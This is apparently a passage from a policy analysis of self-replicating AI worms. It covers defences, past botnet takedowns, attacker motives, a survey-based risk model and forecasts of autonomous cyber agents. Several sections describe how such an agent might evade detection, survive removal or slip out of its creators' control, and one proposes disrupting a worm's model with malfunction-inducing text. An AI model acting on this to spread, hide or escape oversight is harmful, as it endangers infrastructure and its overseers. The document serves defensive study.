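An AI worm gives defenders more to notice than Slammer did. It has to send at least 13.5 GB to copy a 27B model, and running the model keeps a processor busy for long periods. It also fails often, as the Toronto worm did in more than half of its attempts. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, says in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that even basic monitoring could flag some of that worm's activity, such as its repeated attempts to break in.

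Large companies watch most closely for failed attempts to break in. Their login systems record failed logins, and security software reports suspicious programs on individual machines. Many also record how much data their machines exchange, so several gigabytes passing between two workstations that rarely communicate should stand out. They pay less attention to processor use, except on expensive GPUs, and few offices investigate a slow desktop computer.

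An alert helps only if somebody reads it. Suppose a utility's only security analyst has time to check one alert in ten, chosen at random. If a worm sets off a single alert, it has a 10% chance of being checked. If the worm's failures set off ten alerts, the chance that the analyst checks at least one is 65%.

Almost nobody monitors home devices for malware. A television box rarely has security software, and its owner has little reason to check its traffic. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) describes boxes sold through major retailers for about $400 that made their owners' networks relay strangers' internet traffic. *Google shuts down global botnet running on certified Android devices* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Videostrong sold boxes with malware already installed, in an operation that lasted years and got past Google's security tests. Internet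 providers can see how much data a household sends and which addresses it contacts, but not which programs are running on a box.

### Emotet and the return of seized botnets

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its several hundred servers and redirected infected computers to servers under police control, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Police put their own file on the seized servers, and infected computers downloaded it as if it were a routine update. The file cut those computers off from the criminals. The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

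Roughly a million computers received an update that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. But Emotet returned almost ten months after the January seizure, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

Emotet came back with help from Trickbot, a botnet that had survived a takedown in October 2020, when security companies and their partners removed 94% of its core servers. Over the next 11 months, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found more than 140,000 Trickbot victims, and then saw Trickbot spreading Emotet. The mass uninstall had removed Emotet from victims' computers, but people who could release it again were still free. A rogue actor who kept a copy of an AI worm could likewise release it again after a mass uninstall.

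### Cleaning routers and television boxes

In January 2024 the US government announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed malware from hundreds of American routers. Chinese state hackers had used these routers, known together as the KV botnet, to hide their attempts to reach critical infrastructure. Most were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The FBI also blocked the routers' contact with the botnet, but restarting a router undid that protection and left it open to reinfection. Within the year, security researchers reported that the hackers were rebuilding the network from similar old routers.

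A second Chinese botnet, Raptor Train, had more than 200,000 devices, including routers and cameras. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had taken over the operators' servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malware. The operators tried to stop the FBI with a flood of traffic but failed.

US authorities still use these methods. In August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the domains of two hacking platforms that Chinese state-sponsored groups used against American infrastructure. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November federal authorities removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Authorities link Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims.

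The biggest botnet takedowns of 2026 involved household devices. In March, the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had together compromised more than three million devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Government, industry partner to shut down long-running Sality botnet* (2026).

On 2 November, Google announced that it and its partners had cut off XCPE, the botnet of 1.3 million television boxes that Videostrong had built. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the operation should also cut criminals' access to at least ten million other devices. Google took down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, but this doesn't by itself delete the malware from them. It is too early to know whether the botnet will return.

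In January 2026 the start-up Synthient published research on the connection-rental services that Kimwolf's operators had exploited, and dozens of those services then fixed the weakness in their own networks. This protected millions of device owners who had never patched anything. According to Krebs, it also helped to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces whose attacks network operators could handle more easily.

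### Sality, a botnet with no central server

Sality is the closest precedent for a worm with no central server to seize. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and later became a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected computers pass commands directly to one another. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that police work against Sality dates back to 2017.

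Each computer in the Sality botnet kept a list of other machines that relayed messages. The security company CrowdStrike inserted false entries into these lists until the infected computers lost contact with one another and with the operator. The operation cut off more than 15,000 computers on 31 August 2026, according to Martin (2026), *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Nobody has publicly identified the operator, who remains free and might try to rebuild the botnet.

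The disconnected computers still had the malware. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, most owners had not known about it, and a non-profit organisation is working with internet providers to tell them.

Kapko's total of 11 million infected devices appears to be a count of internet addresses, since Techzine's *Police take down 23-year-old Sality botnet* attributes 11 million addresses to the botnet over its lifetime and puts its peak at one million devices. If so, more than 98% of the botnet disappeared in the years before the takedown, presumably because owners cleaned or replaced their computers.

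### Which methods would still work

Cutting the Sality malware off from its operator made it much less dangerous because the infected computers could no longer receive orders. A copy of self-replicating AI already has its instructions and could keep running without an operator, so several of the usual methods would be less effective.

| Method | Used against | Effect on an AI worm with no central server |
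|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers or domains | Emotet, XCPE | Helps if copies download the model or other files from them |
| Breaking the links between machines | Sality | Isolates copies, but those with their own model can continue |
| Sending an uninstaller | Emotet | Works only if copies accept updates |
| Cleaning devices with a court's permission | KV, Gootloader | Works where authorities have a way into each device |
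| Quarantine by internet providers | Mirai | Works if providers can tell which customers have the worm |
| Patching, new passwords and segmentation | Any worm | Works on each machine or network whose owner acts |

Quarantine deserves more attention. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied customers of a Dutch internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. When the provider quarantined customers by restricting their connections and told them why, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Warnings by email alone made no measurable difference. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even when customers received no warning, so quarantine was responsible for only part of the 92%.

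If infections disappeared at a steady rate, clearing 92% of them in 14 days would mean that a device stayed infected for an average of 5.5 days, or 133 hours. That is too long to shrink a worm on television boxes if its attempts to spread never failed, because the average would have to be below a limit of 40 to 74 hours. If only 45% of its attempts succeeded, as in the first generation of Anthropic's notes experiment, the limit would rise to between 90 and 163 hours, and quarantine might be enough.

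Most providers do much less than this. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten compared how quickly countries got rid of Conficker and found that national clean-up centres had no visible effect. An AI worm could therefore survive in neglected household devices for years, even if well-run companies removed it within hours.

### The dispute about patching

Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of" an AI worm, because the worm finds another flaw when someone fixes the first. In the same article, Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, instead recommended the usual defences, including prompt patching, strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login.

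Vazdar is right about any single patch, but each repair still removes some targets for a worm that, like the Toronto one, relies on known flaws and weak settings.

Suppose that 40% of machines on a network lack a certain patch, 30% have a reused password and 20% have an unsafe setting, and that these problems occur independently. About 66% of the machines then have at least one of them. Installing the missing patch everywhere lowers the figure to 44%, and changing the reused passwords as well lowers it to 20%.

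The outbreak can stop growing well before that. Suppose each copy makes five attempts before someone removes it, 66% of attempts reach vulnerable machines, and 39% of those succeed, as in the Toronto tests. Each copy then produces 5 × 0.39 × 0.66, or about 1.3 new copies, and the worm spreads. After the one patch, each copy produces about 0.9, and the worm dies out. Segmentation and changed passwords can have the same effect because they limit how many machines each copy can reach. If each machine had far more flaws, the same repairs would achieve much less.

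The harder problem is fixing flaws before the software spreads. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers began using newly published flaws after about five days. At a steady rate of repair, 6% of affected systems would be fixed by then. Even the slow worm on television boxes could in theory reach a million copies in 23 to 43 days, before such organisations had fixed half their systems.

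### Delay, defend, detect and disrupt

In March 2026, policy researchers proposed a four-layer defence against highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which they define as AI systems that could run long attacks on well-defended networks without human help. The same layers apply to the less capable software considered here.

*Delay* means keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers while defenders prepare. Developers can protect model weights from theft and give trusted defenders access to strong models first. This gives defenders only four to seven months, the gap AISI measured between closed and open-weight models. Meserole warns that competitors can shorten the delay by training models on the outputs of stronger ones, which passes on the abilities without the safeguards.

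Four months can still be useful to an organisation that fixes flaws quickly. If it fixes half of its remaining known flaws every 55 days, it can fix 78% of the original total in 120 days, compared with 34% for an organisation that takes 200 days to fix half.

*Defend* means leaving attackers fewer ways in, through safer software, faster patching and regular tests of an organisation's own network. Hiring people to test a network can cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, so cheaper AI tests could help small organisations most.

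Defenders can detect a self-replicating agent early by sharing warnings and setting up decoys, which are false machines or files that no employee has a reason to open. Singer and colleagues (2025) found in *Perry* that AI attackers used about 90% of their commands on decoys. That is encouraging, but more capable agents may be fooled less often.

*Disrupting* an agent means cutting off its computing power, money or network connections. Cloud companies can suspend accounts, and internet providers can isolate infected networks. Governments could in theory disconnect large parts of the internet, but that would interrupt the services they were trying to protect.

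A more speculative way to disrupt a worm is to give its model text that makes it malfunction. Defenders would normally have little chance to test such text on an unknown attacker, but if the worm ran on an open-weight model they could identify, they could test it on their own copy. Text that worked against one copy of the worm might also work against others running the same model, even if the worm spread by exploiting many different flaws in its targets.

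The four layers are meant to back each other up, since none is reliable alone. Many of the measures have not been tested against capable agents. For infrastructure, defence is the most dependable layer, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack or find its source.

### AI for defenders, and utilities with few staff

AI is already good at finding and repairing flaws in software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, autonomous systems found 86% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68%. They took an average of 45 minutes and cost $152 per task.

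By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes that gave trusted defenders access to their models' hacking skills. Meserole told Congress that AI can also sort through large numbers of alerts and pick out the serious ones. That would help a utility that cannot read them all. His testimony includes no measurements of how much faster utilities have become at repairing flaws or catching intruders.

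Contests like DARPA's measure how quickly someone can write a patch, but utilities are often slow to install one. Staff may have to check that the patch works with old equipment and then find a time to stop the process. If testing and scheduling take 50 days and writing the patch takes five, an AI that writes it instantly shortens the total from 55 days to 50. Some old controllers will never get a patch.

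Small utilities do not seem to have caught up. AI companies began offering their best models to defenders months before the attacks on Minnesota's water systems in July and the federal warning in August. This doesn't prove that AI helps attackers more than defenders overall, because better-run utilities may have prevented attacks that nobody reported.

Small utilities can get the most protection from changes that don't require patching every flaw. Taking a controller off the open internet blocks direct attacks, even those that use undiscovered flaws, and a contractor can often do it in a day. AI could help by listing a utility's equipment and finding forgotten connections, but someone still has to pay for the work and keep the plant running in the meantime.

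## Who might release it, and how large the risk is estimated to be

Premise 6 holds if someone able to release self-replicating AI also wants to. No such release is publicly known, so the evidence is what people did with earlier worms and what experts think people would do now. Halstead and Righetti collected both kinds of evidence. They sort attackers into five classes, taken from the research institute RAND, by the people, time and money each could put into one operation.

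| Attacker | Estimated number | Most it could put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 100 to 1,000 | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10 to 50 | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
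| State such as the US, China or Russia | About 5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The head counts come from a small survey and are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They matter because a large group is likely to include a few people with unusual motives. If one in 100,000 hobbyists wanted to release a destructive worm, that would be about ten people.

### Lone hackers

The researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled a list of 21 very costly cyberattacks between 1998 and 2023. Seventeen were worms, and 13 of those appeared before 2005. Lone hackers wrote, or may have written, eight of the 17 worms. Johansmeyer acknowledges that the list's damage figures are unreliable, but Halstead and Righetti found separate evidence that many of these worms infected huge numbers of machines. ILOVEYOU, an email worm released in 2000, reached about 50 million machines and, by one estimate, took two person-weeks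 to write.

Individuals stopped releasing such worms mainly because doing so became harder. Microsoft introduced better email filters and regular security updates in 2003. A year later it changed the default settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. The decline is therefore poor evidence that hackers have become more responsible. If any hobbyist could release a worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines, Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99% chance that at least one would do so in a given year.

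That strongly supports premise 6, but only four of the 17 worms damaged data, and some of their creators apparently wanted to show off. Someone who enjoys seeing a worm spread may not want to cut off a town's water, though a careless release could still do so.

### Criminals, terrorists and states

Criminals want money, and worms have been a poor way to get it. WannaCry's ransom accounts received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in its payment system. By contrast, North Korea took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted attack and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another. A gang that releases a worm also has to negotiate with thousands of small victims, and the worm may infect computers in the country that shelters the gang.

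Criminals also have reason to avoid attention. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker never used its botnet for a major attack, because the worm had spread so far that it became "too hot to use". Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested DarkSide hackers after the Colonial Pipeline attack caused a diplomatic dispute. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, has said it avoids certain sectors so as not to attract attention.

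Terrorist groups may care much less about prosecution, but Halstead and Righetti know of none that has released a major data-damaging worm. They think a group that had done so would probably have claimed credit.

States have the most skill, but they also have the most to lose. Russia's NotPetya worm damaged companies in Russia itself, and Russia has not released another worm since, even during its full-scale war against Ukraine. Fear of a similar accident may explain this, but Russia may also have preferred to save its best exploits for spying. North Korea has less to fear because it has few computers on the internet and is already under heavy sanctions. But a worm could still hurt North Korea by hitting China, which supplies much of its aid and trade.

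The attacks on American water utilities in 2026 show that a state or its allies may be willing to disrupt infrastructure. But those attackers picked exposed controllers one by one and could stop at any time, so releasing software that nobody can recall is a much bigger step.

### The elite exploit

Halstead and Righetti argue that obtaining an "elite exploit" is the one task that keeps most attackers from creating a worm like WannaCry. Such an exploit requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives administrator rights or higher, and works on more than ten million systems.

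Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for such an exploit, mostly to resell it to governments. If thousands of lone hackers could write them, the price would collapse. In a preliminary count made with the help of an AI model, Halstead found four elite exploits in use by attackers between 2020 and 2024 and five more in 2025. Spyware companies and states had developed or used all nine, and no lone criminal had developed or used any.

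The leak of the American exploits in April 2017 provides a natural experiment. There had been no major worm for years before the leak, and two appeared within about ten weeks of it. Anyone could get the exploits, but North Korea and Russia were the ones that used them to cause great damage. An unknown developer released a worm called EternalRocks, built from seven of the leaked tools, but it carried nothing destructive and the developer withdrew it after press coverage. So either the rest of the work is also fairly hard, or the people who could have done it in time did not want to.

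The bottleneck applies less well to self-replicating AI. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a worm combining many weaker exploits, or an agent that changes its code after release, might do comparable harm without an elite exploit. The Toronto worm got into most of its small network through known flaws and reused passwords.

### The model and the survey

For each class of attacker, the study multiplies three quantities:

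expected yearly damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the chance that attackers in the class can build a data-damaging worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one of them would release it within a year if able. If p is capability times willingness, the five classes combine as follows:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding the five chances would count some years twice, because more than one class of attacker might strike in the same year. The model covers only the first major attack, since that attack might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security. Halstead and Righetti used a damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion.

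They then ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 13 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight experts on cybersecurity and AI. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. The table gives median answers from the second wave, in the order authors / experts / forecasters.

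| Attacker | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| Lone professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| State such as North Korea | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| State such as Russia | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

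Putting these medians directly into the formula gives a yearly chance of attack of about 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the forecasters. The study's own results differ somewhat because they come from simulations over the full range of answers. Almost all of the gap between 4% and 38% comes from different estimates of willingness. If the experts had shared the authors' estimate of willingness but kept their own estimate of capability, their figure would have been about 3%.

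No data-damaging worm on the scale of WannaCry appeared from 2018 to 2025, which allows a rough check of the estimates. If the yearly chance of such a worm had been 38% throughout, the probability of eight years without one would have been only 2%. At a yearly chance of 26% it would have been 9%, and at 4% about 71%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate for those years, although the risk could have risen since.

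### What better AI would add

Respondents also considered a hypothetical future in which open-weight AI models without safeguards let a quarter of lone professionals write elite exploits, given three months of full-time work. According to the risk model, expected yearly damage from the first major attack would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

The first wave had also asked about the risk directly.

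| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without better AI | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with better AI | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, without better AI | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with better AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Each estimate rises three- to fivefold. The dollar totals are less trustworthy than the ratios. The combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya works out to about $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025, and Halstead and Righetti call the much higher starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible.

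The model probably understates the danger from individuals because it assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability. A 25% capability therefore means a one-in-four chance that all lone professionals can write the exploit. In the scenario, however, a quarter of them can, which would be thousands of people.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 lone professionals are willing. If 25% of them can write the exploit and 8% of those can do the rest, each has a 2% chance of being able to build the worm, and the chance that at least one of the 100 can is 87%. Multiplying the class-wide figures instead (0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85) gives 1.7%. The authors say in a footnote that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

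### What the estimate leaves out

The study counts only economic loss from worms that damage data. It excludes agents that rewrite themselves after release and attacks on industrial equipment, so its range of $1 billion to $10 billion is not an estimate of the harm from power or water outages.

The sample is also very small, so one changed answer among four experts can move a median a long way. The authors recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another.

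The survey's capability forecasts are also out of date. In the summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031 and the median forecaster expected it in 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now describe these forecasts as conservative because they predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

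None of the Mythos exploits that Anthropic described had all four elite properties. The closest one fell short because it worked on FreeBSD, which runs on too few machines. Expert teams with large computing budgets produced these exploits, so the results don't show what a lone hacker would achieve. The authors still find it hard to rule out that an open-weight Mythos without safeguards would meet their threshold. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap applies here, such a model could already exist or be close.

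### Safeguards and a head start

The survey compared unrestricted open-weight release with two alternatives. In one, the company keeps the model on its own computers and trains it to refuse requests for exploits. In the other, four large software companies and three organisations of vetted bug hunters get four months with an unrestricted version before its weights become public. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought each alternative would lower the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

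Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly the least skilled attackers. More skilled attackers could get round the protections or steal the weights, and then sell exploits as a service. Respondents also pointed out that a company can have trouble telling an attacker from a legitimate researcher.

Critics of the head start mainly complained that four months is too short for defenders to check so much software. Some added that the eventual public release would cancel the benefit, which seems too pessimistic because repaired flaws stay repaired. The delay before owners install the repairs matters more. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months, which would fit inside a four-month head start if defenders found the flaws early. Utilities with old equipment are much slower.

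Anthropic's Mythos model makes delays in installing patches more dangerous. In one test it wrote working exploits for 18 of 21 newly patched Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Anthropic initially limited the model to about 150 vetted organisations, giving defenders early access.

### The case that armies will build such agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, are much more worried about states. Their argument runs as follows:

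1. AI tools can already carry out almost every stage of a cyberattack separately, so the remaining work is mostly to join them into one agent.
2. States have strong reasons to build such agents and to aim them at infrastructure.
3. An agent that copies itself across the world's networks could replace the copies it loses, so nobody could be sure of having removed it.
4. A state could therefore lose control of a weapon aimed at electricity, water or fuel.

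Later work partly supports the technical claim. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar admitted that deciding what to do once inside a network was the weakest step. Experiments with the Toronto worm and on AISI's test ranges have since combined the stages of an attack in laboratories. But the paper's worked example is an attack on office data, in which an agent wipes an election commission's records. It leaves out the hardest part of attacking a power station, which is understanding how that particular plant works.

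They argue that a state could coerce others by threatening their civilian services. An agent could also retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut it off from the internet, which might appeal to countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They expect rivalry to push states into using such agents before testing them properly.

This seems to contradict the 3% to 5% that Halstead and Righetti and the forecasters give for the willingness of the most capable states. But the two views are partly compatible, because a state can build a weapon and keep it for years without using it. A worm that might spread back to the state's own systems is also a weak threat. Theft is the more convincing danger for this question, because a rogue actor could release something it could never have built. Dubber and Lazar point to the American exploits that leaked in 2017, and warn governments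 against lending self-replicating agents to proxy groups.

The claim that nobody could remove such an agent depends on running one model across many distant machines. Dubber and Lazar concede that this would be slow and unreliable, but regard the problems as "engineering hurdles" that well-funded states might overcome within a few years. Zhou and Freeman later linked 15 television boxes and got 0.39 tokens per second, so running a model this way was still slow in 2026, at least on cheap hardware. A utility can also protect itself without removing every copy of the agent.

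One of the three objections the paper answers is that AI agents are too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar argue that computer networks follow clear rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage without any intelligence. This reply is good for office networks but weaker for industrial controllers, whose signals mean different things at different plants.

Another objection is that copying a large model would attract attention. One answer is that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent would not need to install its whole model on every machine. But a worm would have to avoid detection on many transfers rather than one. If defenders noticed one transfer in ten, it would have only a 12% chance of making 20 transfers unseen.

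The last objection is that governments could ban these weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt a ban would work, because a state cannot prove what weapons it has without revealing them, and code spreads far more easily than uranium. They would prefer governments to limit the spread of such agents, study ways to disable them and keep manual controls working. They make a reasonable case that the danger is possible, but they give no probability, and their argument is not enough to tell whether the risk is 1% or 30%.

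### When such agents might arrive

The policy researchers who proposed the four-layer defence in March 2026 also estimated that highly autonomous cyber-capable agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They meant agents that could do the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months.

The researchers based their estimate on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers assumed that an agent would need a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, and that horizons double every seven months for software tasks and every eight months for cyberattack tasks.

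The non-profit evaluator METR has since reported much faster progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table repeats the calculation at that rate and adds a stricter version that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

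| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at the original rate | Date at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 | 4.9 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| Cyberattacks, 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Late summer 2027 |
| Software at 80% success, 55 minutes in December 2025 | 7.7 | Mid-2030 | Spring 2028 |

The faster rate brings the whole forecast forward to 2027 or early 2028, but that rate might be too fast. METR also found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Growth from 6 hours 34 minutes to 27 hours in 11 months is one doubling every 5.4 months, although the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. The cyberattack row is also based on the assumption that cyberattack skills improve as quickly as programming skills, which METR's figure does not establish.

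Such an agent also needs more than a long time horizon. METR's tasks have checkable answers, and nobody is trying to catch the model while it works. The forecast concerns the best models, most of which are hosted and far too big for a worm to carry. But an agent can copy itself long before it can run a month-long campaign, and Palisade's Qwen models copied themselves in 2026.

### The tightest limit for each attacker

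Skill is the tightest limit on lone hackers. Enough of them are willing, and renting one GPU for a week costs about $230 to $1,200, which is roughly within a hobbyist's budget. Better open-weight models directly reduce the skill they need, so this group's prospects could change fastest. The skill needed to disrupt a well-run plant is much harder to come by than the skill needed to spread.

Terrorist groups are probably also limited more by skill than by willingness, though with no past cases this is close to a guess. A few might recruit ten experienced hackers. Criminal groups are limited by willingness, because ransomware aimed at chosen victims pays better and brings less trouble. But they have a reason to capture large numbers of devices to rent out, as the owners of the television-box botnets did, and a gang that used self-replicating AI to do this might cause an outage by accident.

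Opinion is divided on whether states like North Korea would release a data-damaging worm. The authors think such a state almost certainly would not, and probably could not write an elite exploit, while the median expert puts willingness at 57%. Lack of skill and unwillingness may both hold such a state back. The United States, China and Russia have the skill and the computing power, so the limit for them is willingness, which a major war could change quickly. Even for them, precise physical damage is expensive. Estimates of the cost of Stuxnet's code run from $3 million to $20 million, but the whole operation, including spies and copies of the Iranian centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

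Computing power is not the main obstacle to a first release for any of these attackers, but it becomes an obstacle once the worm has to run on the machines it captures. A rich state can rent more GPUs than a hobbyist for the first copies, but both will find the same kinds of devices on their victims' networks, such as cameras, office computers and television boxes.
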